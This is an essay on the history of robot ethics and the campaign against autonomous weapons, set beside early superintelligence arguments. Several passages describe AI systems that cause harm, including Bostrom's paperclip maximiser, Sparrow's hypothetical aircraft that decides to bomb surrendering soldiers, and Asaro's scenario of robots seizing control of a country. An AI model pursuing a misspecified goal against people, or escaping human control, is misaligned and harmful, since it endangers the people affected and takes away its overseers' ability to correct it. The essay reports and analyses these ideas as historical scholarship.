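# Robot ethics and the campaign against autonomous weapons as an origin of concern about AI

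## Two worries about machines that act on their own

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should design and use robots, and who is responsible for what robots do. From about 2001, a small number of roboticists, philosophers and arms-control physicists took up the subject of weapons that pick their own targets. Armies were planning such weapons, and these researchers wanted states to limit or ban them. Their campaign led to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 and, later, to talks among states at the United Nations that continue in 2026.

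In the same years, another small group was warning about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Their warnings contributed to the field of AI alignment, which works on making capable AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Both groups worried about machines that act without a person deciding each step, but whether they had the same worry depends on what each group meant.

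### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense, which adopted it in 2012 and kept it nearly word for word in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive now in force. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, states had no agreed definition at the time of that revision, and the 2012 wording was widely used in the international debate. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, since the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

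The important word is "selects". Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, described a weapon that the US Air Force then had in development, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. It was a turbine-powered munition with a laser radar. Its makers meant it to search an area of 33 square miles, recognise a tank or an anti-aircraft missile launcher there, choose among three configurations of its warhead, and attack. A commander would choose the area and the moment of launch. Nobody would choose the tank. (An order to destroy any tank of a certain model does not count as choosing, because under the directive a model of tank is a class of targets and an operator has to pick a particular tank or a particular formation.)

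The Predator drone, by contrast, was a remotely operated weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon whose targets a human operator chooses. When Predators fired missiles during the American invasion of Afghanistan, a crew on the ground watched the video, picked the target and released the missile. In the jargon of the time, such a weapon had a "man in the loop". Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who later helped found ICRAC, still included the Predator in his survey of autonomous systems. Writers in that decade used these terms loosely, so a reader of the early papers has to check each time which kind of weapon the writer means.

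The line between the two depends on whether the machine can select and attack targets without further human input, not on how intelligent it is. New software could move a Predator across that line without any change an outsider could see. The directive counts such a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it, but it classifies a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft as semi-autonomous. It does not cover mines, although they also explode without a person deciding to set them off.

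The campaigners made different demands for autonomous weapons and for those under human control. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders wanted states to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems. For "man in the loop" systems, they asked only for limits on their range and weapons, and on deploying them in threatening ways.

Two rules of the laws of war are central to the dispute. Distinction, which Sparrow and other philosophers usually call discrimination, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. If an attack passes that test, proportionality requires that the civilian harm the attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Suppose a LOCAAS correctly recognises a tank standing next to a full school bus. Distinction permits an attack on the tank, but proportionality may still forbid it. Even with a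 better sensor, somebody would have to weigh the expected harm to the children against the military value of destroying that tank at that point in the battle.

Sparrow worried about a later generation of machines that would have something like beliefs and values of their own and would be hard to predict because they could learn from experience. To support the idea that such machines might be built, he pointed to writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected artificial intelligence to match and then surpass human abilities. He did not think that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raised any new ethical question.

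### The intelligence explosion

That expectation is older than either group. Alan Turing was already saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early arguments. But the version that the later worriers built on comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that later writers usually date to 1965, argued roughly as follows:

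1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

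Good opens the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was not writing a warning, and the problem of control appears only in the proviso to step 5.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. That a machine can improve on its makers' design does not mean the improvements will keep coming. If the first round of redesign adds a gain *g*, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before, the total gain is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. If *r* is one half, the total never exceeds 2*g*, however many rounds there are, and there is no explosion. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier or harder to get. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who did most to revive the argument,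 was more careful. In a later paper that starts from Good's paragraph, he treated the growth rate of what he called cognitive reinvestment as an open problem.

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he wanted to hasten the intelligence explosion. Within a few years he had come to think that the explosion would go badly unless somebody first solved the control problem, which Good had raised in a proviso, and the Institute changed its purpose. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its new aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

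Good's five steps give no reason to expect a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one. On their view, intelligence determines how well a machine achieves its goal, but not what that goal is. A designer who specifies the goal slightly wrong therefore ends up with an extremely capable machine pursuing the wrong thing. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to make paperclips starts turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It bears people no ill will, but they are in the way, and nobody will get a second chance to correct the mistake. Bostrom had argued the year before that dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects deserve their own category, which he called existential risks.

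The argument, as it stood by 2009, makes four assumptions about machine intelligence. The first is that intelligence is a general capacity that a machine can have more of, rather than a bundle of separate skills that depend on a human body and upbringing. The second is that a machine can repeatedly use its intelligence to improve itself, with each round producing further gains. The third is that its goals stay the same as its ability grows, so the paperclip machine never becomes wise enough to see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The fourth is that intelligence can be converted into power over the physical world. The argument does not require consciousness, a robot body or an army. A reader who rejects the first assumption has no reason to consider the others, and several of the weapons campaigners rejected it.

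The explosion is also called the technological singularity, a term used by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge in 1993 and by Kurzweil in 2005. The word "singularitarian" comes from this term. Here it means someone who thinks that machines may soon improve themselves past human intelligence, and that this is the central fact about AI. Some people have adopted the label and others have used it as an insult, but this report uses it only as a description. A singularitarian may or may not welcome the singularity. Kurzweil looked forward to it, while Yudkowsky, by 2009, mostly dreaded what would happen if nobody prepared.

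### Independence, sameness and influence

In the same decade, two groups warned about machines that act on their own. If they reached the same conclusion independently, their agreement would support it more strongly than either group's warning could alone. The mathematician William Rowan Hamilton compared this kind of agreement to two people hearing the same voice, which makes each more confident that he is not imagining it.

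Hamilton's remark survives in Merton (1963), *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the name "multiples" to similar discoveries that scientists make independently. They are common, and the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them by 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools are available and enough people are looking at the problem. Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The caution that people have also arrived independently at the same errors therefore carries some weight coming from him.

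On Merton's account, it would not be very surprising if two groups reached the same concern independently, because everyone could see the faster processors, cheaper sensors and military funding. But establishing such a parallel arrival requires separate evidence that neither group got the idea from the other and that both feared the same thing for the same reason.

Independence is hard to establish because people forget what they have read. Merton tells of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who published a textbook in 1956 in which he and his co-author numbered each table by the page it appeared on. An economist wrote to say that a 1932 handbook had already done this. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his own office, that he did not recall ever opening it, and that he might well have seen the numbering there and forgotten. So when a campaigner says that he owed nothing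 to the superintelligence writers, or one of them says the reverse, the statement is evidence but not proof, even if it is sincere. Dates, citations and meetings are stronger evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. Sparrow's references to Kurzweil and Moravec prove that he knew of the idea of machines that exceed people, but not that his worry came from it.

Whether two ideas are the same is a separate question from whether they arose independently. Sigmund Freud, whom Merton quotes at length, distinguished the two in a single sentence when he answered the charge that psychoanalysis merely repeated the work of the French psychologist Pierre Janet. Freud replied that psychoanalysis was historically independent of Janet's discoveries and also that its content was different.

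One way to test whether two writers had the same idea is to ask what the central message of each one's work was. Patinkin (1989) applied this test to the long-standing claim that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki independently found the theory that John Maynard Keynes published in his *General Theory* of 1936. In a book on the same controversy, Patinkin also applied it to a group of Swedish economists, the Stockholm school, and rejected both claims. He found that these economists had largely been working on other problems, and that where they did treat Keynes's problem, the treatment was not central to their work. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* argues that the test neglects the established sociology of knowledge, but it is still useful. Under this test, a philosopher who writes thirty pages about dead civilians and one line about machines running out of control does not count as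 a theorist of superintelligence.

Similar wording proves very little about whether the two worries concern the same danger. Turing in 1951 thought that people "should have to expect the machines to take control". In 2010 a majority of the participants at ICRAC's workshop in Berlin signed a statement against "the loss of human control" over security and the conduct of war. But Turing's machines take control because they outthink people, while the Berlin signatories were answering the claim that armies must let robots decide for themselves in order to defeat other armies. These might be two routes to the same danger, or they might be separate dangers.

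Influence is a third matter. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century natural philosopher, made many discoveries that remained unknown after his death, so he did not influence the people who later made them again. Conversely, an argument can influence a reader who uses it for a purpose its author never had in mind. If an AI-safety researcher cites the weapons campaigners in 2015, that is evidence that the campaigners influenced the later field, but not evidence about whether the two groups shared a worry in 2005.

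## 2001–2008: The first warnings about robots that choose their targets

The plans that alarmed the first campaigners were public. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, the US Congress set a goal of having a third of ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, later cited that target in his warnings. The US Army's Future Combat Systems project was more ambitious. As Sparrow described it, the Army wanted to replace its main battle tank with a network of vehicles light enough to travel anywhere in the world by transport plane, supported by robot aircraft and robot artillery. Many of the vehicles, perhaps all, could operate with nobody on board. Journalists called this a robot army. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008) gives the project's estimated cost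 as more than $230 billion.

Uncrewed vehicles can still have human operators, but Sharkey cited two documents as evidence that all the American services gave high priority to robots that would find and destroy targets without human intervention. In 2005 a committee of the US National Research Council urged the Navy and the Marine Corps to exploit autonomous vehicles "aggressively", and in December 2007 the Department of Defense published a roadmap for uncrewed systems extending to 2032.

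Planners wanted such robots largely because they hoped one soldier could launch a large attack by many machines, on the ground and in the air. Sharkey points out in *Killing Made Easy* that one soldier cannot steer several robots at once, so the robots would have to make most of the decisions themselves. Officials denied that these would include decisions to kill. When Sparrow wrote to the manager of Future Combat Systems in April 2002, the manager was quick to insist that a human operator would approve every decision to fire. Sparrow doubted that the promise would last. He expected air combat to become too fast for human reactions and enemies to attack the radio link between operator and weapon. Once one country had weapons that could work without the link, the others would have a strong reason to build them too.

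The first armed ground robots reached Iraq in June 2007. They were three small machines called SWORDS, which cost a reported $200,000 each and could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. A soldier fired them by remote control. As far as Sharkey could tell, nobody ever used them in action. An Army official said this was because the gun made unintended movements when soldiers first switched the robot on. US special forces gave a magazine a different reason, which was that Taliban fighters could wait for the robot to roll past, tip it over and take the gun. These robots prompted the newspaper warnings of 2007, but the people who issued the warnings were worried about later robots that would choose their own targets.

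Some roboticists saw autonomous weapons as a choice for their own profession. *No Evil Robots*, an undated web page on the computing-science site of Simon Fraser University in Canada, links to press reports from 2003 to 2008 and asks robotics researchers to decide whether they want to build such weapons. It argues that a person who sends a robot runs less risk than a soldier and may feel less responsible for the deaths, so armies may use these weapons more often. The page also urges readers to stop evil robots from taking over the world, but this looks like a joke, and the argument does not depend on it.

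In January 2004 the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio and his colleagues held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, where the new term "roboethics" entered general use. But the four people who did most to turn worry about robot weapons into a campaign do not seem to have started there. In a volume of interviews published by the Austrian defence ministry in 2010, each was asked how he had become interested in military robots, and none mentioned Sanremo.

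### Who answers for a robot's war crime

Sparrow (2010), in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, said that he had been interested in the ethics of war since he began studying philosophy at 17, because Australian governments kept following the United States into wars. He came to robots later, when he wrote about hypothetical artificial intelligences to test arguments in moral psychology, and about robot pets such as Sony's Aibo to explore virtue and deception. While reading about robotics for the work on pets, he noticed how much of the research the military paid for. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow*, he similarly said that robots had first interested him as examples for old philosophical questions about moral status. His notes to *Killer Robots* show that he was collecting material on weapons by 2002, five years before the article appeared.

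That article starts from the premise that a war is fought justly only if somebody is answerable for every death in it. Sparrow thinks an army that kills without meeting this condition treats its enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. The condition also matters for a practical reason, because a war crimes trial needs a defendant.

He then imagines an intelligent aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A court would try a human pilot who did this, which raises the question of whom it should try when the aircraft made the decision.

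The programmers would be at fault if they had been careless, but in this hypothetical case they were not. If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army accepted the risk when it bought the aircraft. A machine that learns may also come to act more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

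The commander seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and armies proposed to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this comparison breaks down as weapons become more autonomous, because it becomes less fair to punish an officer for a choice the machine made. A shell misses because nobody can predict its flight exactly, whereas the aircraft chose to kill the prisoners, and its orders influenced that choice but did not determine it.

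Sparrow considers whether a court could try the aircraft itself. He argues that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if people can punish it, and that punishment must involve suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people. If they later learned it was innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. Such a robot would be a moral person, so an army that sent it to war to spare human soldiers would have to mourn its loss as it mourns theirs.

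Sparrow compares intelligent weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the officer does not control what the child does, yet the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks intelligent weapons would be in the same position. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow holds that somebody must be answerable for each death, and he concludes that sending such machines to war would be unethical.

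#### How intelligent the machine has to be

The argument applies only to a very capable machine. In the 2010 interview, Sparrow separated three cases. The operator is responsible for a remotely operated weapon. A weapon that reacts automatically, however sophisticated its computer, is comparable to a landmine, and responsibility belongs to whoever laid it, ordered it or designed it. Only a machine with something like genuine artificial intelligence creates the gap in responsibility, and he said that no existing military robot came anywhere near this. *Killer Robots* therefore gives no special reason to object to the LOCAAS munition, even though Sparrow cited it early in the article to show that the problem was pressing.

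Sparrow cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the historian George Dyson, alongside Kurzweil and Moravec, for the claim that such machines might be built. He reported their view that the machines would be conscious and would arrive before the end of the century. His notes do not cite Good, Vinge, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and nothing in the article depends on machines that improve themselves. He used the forecasts as a source of hypothetical cases but did not endorse them. He believed machines would never become moral persons, and he thought the difficulty of assigning blame was itself a sign that fully autonomous machines were further off than their advocates claimed.

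One of Sparrow's notes comes closer to the concerns of the later field of AI alignment than anything in his main text. He explains that the aircraft's "reasons" need not resemble human motives. They could come from a calculation based on objectives its makers had given it, such as preserving friendly forces, damaging enemy morale and gathering data on new bombs. He thought it quite plausible that armies would program such objectives and that the aircraft might then calculate that massacring prisoners was the best action. Bostrom's paperclip machine goes wrong in much the same way, by pursuing the goal it was given without regard for what its makers left out. Sparrow does not develop the point. He uses the example to establish that an atrocity need not be an error, then returns to the question of blame.

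#### What the critics reply

The most common reply is that the commander is responsible. An officer who uses a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks the wrong people is reckless, and we blame reckless people for the results of their actions even when they could not have predicted or controlled those results in detail. A version of this reply was in print before *Killer Robots*, and Sparrow cites a 2002 article in a US Air Force journal that defends it.

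The reply works for weapons like landmines, as Sparrow's own division of the cases implies, but it is weaker for a machine that is usually reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that trained soldiers make an unlawful attack once in a thousand engagements and an intelligent robot does so once in ten thousand. A commander who sends the robot is not being reckless, because he has picked the safer option. If the robot then deliberately bombs prisoners, it seems that nobody is guilty, although a soldier who did the same would be.

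One such case may not be enough to condemn the weapon. Sparrow grants that wars contain accidents for which nobody is to blame, and his principle rules out only weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people they kill. An atrocity once in ten thousand engagements is not typical. He could answer that the robot also chose its lawful targets, so nobody is responsible for those deaths either. But this works only if the robot is a real agent. If it is an elaborate device, the commander did all the killing with it. Sparrow later accepted a related point in *Robots and respect*, which examines the objection that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He said the strongest form of this objection depends on thinking of the robot itself as doing the killing.

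Another solution is to hold the commander liable for every death, whether or not he was at fault, a rule that lawyers call strict liability. Sparrow had called this unfair in 2007. By 2010 he thought that armies would probably adopt the rule and that, if they did use such machines, everyone else would have to insist on it. But strict liability could make an officer who had done nothing wrong legally responsible, and Sparrow's original condition required someone to be morally responsible as well.

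Sparrow's argument may also apply to weapons that a human fires. He extends it to a fighter pilot whose computer sorts incoming radar data and marks each aircraft on the screen as friend or enemy. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the computer marked it wrongly, it is no longer clear that the pilot is to blame. By this reasoning, requiring a human to fire the weapon, as most campaigners later demanded, would not ensure that someone can be held responsible.

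### Wars that are easier to start

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, had the closest early contact with forecasts of superhuman machines. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) recalled that he was writing a dissertation on the history of cybernetic brain models when someone asked him to review a book by Moravec about robots with human-level minds. He found "pretty wild speculations" in it. Moravec seemed to treat thinking as pure form that would one day escape from matter, and Asaro thought this ignored the role of physical processes in thought and computing. The review turned his attention to robots as physical things. He made a documentary, *Love Machine* (2001), about whether anyone could build a robot that loved a person, and the film led to an invitation to write a paper on robot ethics.

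While preparing that paper, Asaro read the work of Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two philosophers studying how to build machines that make moral decisions. He wanted robot ethics to be more practical and keep real robots from harming people. He found that such harm was most likely in military applications, which also received by far the most money. His worry about weapons came partly from rejecting Moravec's picture of the mind, and it cannot have come from accepting Moravec's forecast.

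Asaro's 2008 paper, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, applies the American philosopher Michael Walzer's account of just-war theory to robots. The theory covers when a state may go to war and, separately, how it may fight. Most discussion of robots dealt with the fighting, but Asaro also considered the decision to go to war. Leaders who expect their soldiers to die have a reason to hesitate. Robots weaken that reason, so some wars that leaders would have avoided will take place. Even if the robots obeyed every rule about civilians, the world could be worse off because it would have more wars.

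Anything that protects soldiers lowers the threshold for war to some extent, including body armour and cruise missiles, and few people want to ban body armour. The objection therefore has to be that robots lower it much further. Asaro's best evidence came from American drone strikes in Pakistan. Drones allowed the United States to kill people in a country with which it was not at war. Without them, it would have needed Pakistan's open consent or an official extension of the Afghan war, or it would have had to risk losing pilots and commandos. But a human operator fires each missile from a Predator drone, so while the strikes support the claim about the threshold, they also show that the danger does not depend on the machine's autonomy, let alone its intelligence.

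In his 2008 paper, Asaro imagines robots seizing control of a country in a kind of revolution and asks whether another state would have just cause to intervene, according to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*. He uses the scenario to test just-war theory and doesn't explain how machines would become capable of a takeover. He concludes that the theory makes robot soldiers neither wholly acceptable nor wholly unacceptable.

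Two years later Asaro argued for an international ban on all autonomous lethal systems, drawing on a debate about nuclear strategy. In the 1980s some supporters of the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme had said that people react too slowly to a nuclear attack, so the response should be automatic. Asaro replied that they were considering only the emergency the system was built for. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each year there is a one in ten thousand chance of an attack too fast for human operators, and a one in a thousand chance that an automatic system starts a nuclear war by mistake. Even if the system would stop every real attack, switching it on makes catastrophe ten times as likely. He thought people miss this because almost any precaution seems justified when the whole world is at stake. The stakes are lower with battlefield robots, but he expected people to make the same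 error. A designer can show that a robot does better than a person in a defined situation, but it is hard to measure how widespread use of such robots would affect strategy and politics.

### Limits before the weapons exist

The physicist Jürgen Altmann approached robots as one more military technology. He had studied the scientific and technical problems of disarmament since 1985, according to his short Lawfare biography, *Jürgen Altmann*. Some of this work was on automatic sensors that let the parties to a peace agreement check on each other. He also assessed how new weapons would affect international security. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann (2010) dated his interest in military robots to 2000–2001, when a German association of scientists working on disarmament ran joint projects on preventive arms control. He worked on microsystems technology (very small sensors and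 machines), and the robots he considered were mostly small too. In a 2006 study of military nanotechnology, he made limits on uncrewed vehicles a prominent recommendation.

Preventive arms control means limiting a weapon by agreement before it is widely deployed. The aim is to act early, because governments find it easier to forgo a weapon they do not yet have than to give up one their armed forces rely on. In the research project he was directing in 2010, Altmann first listed the armed uncrewed systems that already existed or were in development. He then estimated what they would be able to do over the next twenty years, and when. Next he assessed the dangers that the likely systems posed, and finally asked which limits states could agree on and how they could check that others complied.

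Some of the dangers he identified were technical problems of arms control. The treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe relied on set definitions to count tanks and combat aircraft. An armed robot vehicle might fall outside the definition of a tank, and states could disagree about whether an armed drone was a combat aircraft. A country could then build up its forces without formally breaking the treaty. Export controls did not solve the problem. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states, covered drones that could carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but did not limit what its own members deployed.

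Altmann also feared war by accident. Sparrow, who had come to share this concern by 2010, described how such a war might start. In his scenario, rival powers keep heavily armed drones on permanent patrol just outside each other's airspace. As long as people make the decisions, someone can pause to check whether a radar signal is real. If the drones can attack on their own, machines control what he called "a trigger for war". Altmann thought the resulting conflict could escalate to nuclear war. Even two simple programs that return fire quickly would be enough for this to happen, and faster responses would increase the danger.

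Altmann considered the laws of war the most pressing issue. He thought computers would be unable to assess a complicated battle as well as a capable human commander for at least one or two decades, so in principle the existing rules of distinction and proportionality already prohibited autonomous attack for that period. He still wanted an explicit requirement that a person decide on each use of a weapon, because he expected military and political pressure to put autonomous weapons into use long before they were good enough.

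Preventive arms control is hard to time. Sparrow pointed out that the United States and Israel had a clear lead in robotic weapons and were unlikely to accept limits until rivals could threaten them with similar weapons. By then the weapons would be widespread, and an agreement would prevent little. Sparrow accepted this and recommended starting with agreements between pairs of rivals, covering matters such as the vehicles' range, munitions, time in the air and degree of autonomy.

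When Altmann describes how he came to the subject, he names disarmament research, microsystems and nanotechnology, but no writer on superintelligence. This is unsurprising, since arms control specialists had been asking how weapons affect the balance between states for decades before robots arrived.

### A roboticist reads the plans

Sharkey was the only one of the four who had built his career in artificial intelligence. He had worked for about thirty years across psychology, computing and robotics. Other academics knew him best for his research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and the British public knew him as the robot expert on BBC television. In *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, Sharkey (2010) said that he had no background in ethics. A research fellowship paid him to talk with the public about science, and journalists began asking him about military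 robots. He read every American military plan for robots he could get. Because he knew how limited the technology was, the plans set "extreme alarm bells ringing". He then taught himself the laws of war. According to *Noel Sharkey*, a biographical page from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, his work on the ethics of robots dates from 2006.

Sharkey's warning reached a large audience in August 2007, when the *Guardian* published his article on the armed robots in Iraq. He published a longer version, with references, in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility in winter 2008. He had little objection to remotely operated weapons, which he thought carried the same responsibilities as an ordinary air strike. He feared that armies would hand decisions about life and death to machines that are "not bright enough to be called stupid". In February 2008 he repeated the warning at the Royal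 United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Press reports that he had called such robots a threat to humanity reminded some readers of the *Terminator* films, but his published argument was based on how little the machines could understand.

Sharkey's argument about distinction has three parts, set out most compactly in the *Science* article of December 2008. First, a programmer can easily write an instruction not to shoot civilians, but the computer then needs a definition of a civilian, and the laws of war do not supply a usable one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Second, even with a good definition, the robot would need sensors that could apply it. The sensors of the time might distinguish a person from a wall, but not an insurgent without a uniform from a shopkeeper. Third, a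 robot with perfect sensors would still have to understand what people were doing. *Killing Made Easy* mentions children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A soldier may recognise at once that he should not fire in such situations, but nobody can list them all in advance.

Sharkey objected to a US Navy proposal that machines should target only other machines and leave people to target people. He argued that a robot cannot destroy a rifle without endangering the person holding it, and that it may not recognise a rifle at all. For example, if a child held out her ice cream to share it with the robot, the robot might mistake it for a weapon and shoot her.

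Sharkey argued that no objective measure of proportionality exists by which a computer could weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, a judgement that depends on a commander's experience. But if no such measure exists, human commanders lack one too, and Sharkey knew how badly they could judge. He described a drone strike on a village in which several children died. Senior American officers reportedly said that they had known of the risk to the children and thought the al-Qaeda leader they were after was worth it. DNA tests later showed that the leader had not been there. Sharkey asked whether the officers would have made the same calculation if American schoolchildren had been visiting the village. The example counts against people as well as machines, but Sharkey still preferred people because they can be held to account.

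Marcus Schulzke, in *Robots as weapons in just wars*, answers the argument about distinction by lowering the standard a robot must meet. Its makers can program it to fire only on the most clearly hostile targets, so it need not identify every combatant, and it will not be tired or frightened when it decides. This is a good reply for a tank battle in a desert, but it is less convincing for the fighting Sharkey had in mind, where the child with the empty rifle looks as hostile as anyone. Schulzke himself advises against using robots to fight insurgencies, because they may alienate the population.

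Better technology would affect the four men's arguments differently. If engineers built a robot that could recognise the child's situation, Sharkey's argument about distinction would be much weaker. Asaro's worry about easier wars would remain and might grow, since leaders would trust the robots more. Sparrow's responsibility gap would appear only once robots were that capable. People who feared superintelligence would also worry more as machines improved, so on this point Sparrow, though he feared something different, was closer to them than Sharkey was.

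Sharkey also predicted an arms race. He estimated that robots cost 80 per cent less in 2006 than in 1990. South Korea and Israel had deployed armed robots on their borders, and China, India, Russia, Singapore and Britain were using more military robots. He expected autonomy to arrive piecemeal, with little warning before a weapon began to choose its own targets. His figures are better evidence that robots were spreading than that autonomy was, since nearly all the machines he counted were for surveillance and bomb disposal or had a human operator.

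About half of the *Science* article has nothing to do with war. Sharkey worried that parents might leave children with robot minders for days at a time and that families might leave old people in the care of machines. Throughout the article, he warned that people would hand over tasks to robots that could not understand them, and that nobody was making rules. He cited Sparrow's papers on robot pets and care of the elderly in the part on care, so he knew some of Sparrow's work by the end of 2008. He did not cite *Killer Robots* or any of the writers on superintelligence.

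The first traceable case of his warnings reaching singularitarian readers was on 20 August 2007, when Kurzweil's website carried an extract from the *Guardian* article. The extract, which survives as The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), included the line about machines not bright enough to be called stupid.

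## 2006–2010: Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin expected armies to build the weapons that Sharkey feared, and he set out to make those weapons comply with the laws of war. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology and had worked on robots since the 1980s. Unlike the four campaigners, he traced his interest in the subject to the 2004 roboethics symposium at Sanremo. He recalled in an interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), that he was introduced there to the Geneva Conventions and the Vatican's views on ethics. Robots were also starting to be used outside the laboratory, and he decided that he was partly responsible for what they would do there.

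In 2006 Arkin asked the US Army Research Office to fund a study of ethics in armed robots. It gave him $300,000 over three years, less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project had been "a hard sell", though nobody had ridiculed the idea. The Army was already considering autonomous weapons. Arkin cited a 2007 Army call for proposals that left the final decision to attack with a human operator but added that fully autonomous attacks "should also be considered". Lecture slides from Tufts University reproduce the call.

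### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that a robot could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though he does not expect it to behave perfectly. Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in November 2006. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger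 were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

A robot need not be angry or afraid, and it does not have to protect itself. It can therefore hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if the enemy destroys it as a result. Arkin thought this removed the soldier's usual reason to shoot before being sure. He also expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Engineers could build a robot without that weakness. A robot that worked alongside soldiers could also watch them and report their crimes.

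Some of these advantages do not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot with a camera could report war crimes. The crew of a remotely operated drone is also out of danger, so it can wait before firing. Arkin replies that drone crews still wrongly kill civilians, and that distance may make killing easier by hiding its results. His reply is fair, but it implies that removing the fear of death is not enough to produce restraint.

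The survey is also weak evidence about unlawful killing. It covered blows, damaged property and attitudes, so it does not provide a rate of war crimes that a robot would have to improve on. Arkin cites an older study of Vietnam veterans, in which all the men who had been in heavy combat had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants, but that figure does not separate the witnesses from those who took part.

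A larger problem is that the troops in the survey were fighting insurgents among civilians, and Arkin did not want his robots used in that kind of war. He told Weng that armies should restrict them to intense fighting between states and to narrow tasks such as clearing a building or countering snipers. According to *Robot warriors to get guide to ethics* (2009), a news report, he designed his system for a war zone that civilians have already left. Robots might save some civilians in such a war, but we cannot estimate how many from the Iraq figures, and robots restricted in this way would not have helped the Iraqis whom those troops mistreated.

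Arkin spent the first year of the grant on an online survey. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), he reported to the Army that 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. Sixty-nine per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start, as Asaro feared. Yet 59 per cent thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the opposition to robots that kill did not come from people who disliked the technology.

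### How the governor works

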